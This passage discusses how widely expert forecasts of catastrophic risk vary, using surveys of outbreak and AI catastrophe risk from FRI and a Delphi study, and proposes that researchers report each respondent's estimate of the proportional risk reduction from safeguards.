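In the survey of 77 forecasters, a quarter put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. Those figures differ by a factor of 200, whereas the safeguards in the earlier survey changed the median by a factor of three. A median doesn't show this disagreement, which is wide enough to lead to opposite conclusions about how much to spend on screening.

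After learning the trial's result and seeing one another's forecasts, 65 people answered again. Their forecasts were closer together than before, and their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but some people may have shifted their forecasts towards the group's, which would narrow the range without making anyone more accurate.

Experts normally disagree widely on these subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on cyber risk. Choosing a different panel could therefore change an estimate by more than many defences would.

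The two large surveys of 2026 are also hard to reconcile. FRI's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent or more. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, and the Delphi study also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy. But its threshold for deaths was a million, not 50, which makes the gap harder to explain.

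Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about what proportion of it a defence would remove. One might expect screening to cut the risk from 1 to 0.3 per cent, and another from 0.01 to 0.003 per cent, but both would expect a 70 per cent reduction. To find out whether experts agree in this way, researchers would have to calculate the reduction separately for each respondent and report the spread. FRI did a similar calculation in 2026 for the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI. Doing this for safeguards would be more useful than reporting the difference between two medians.
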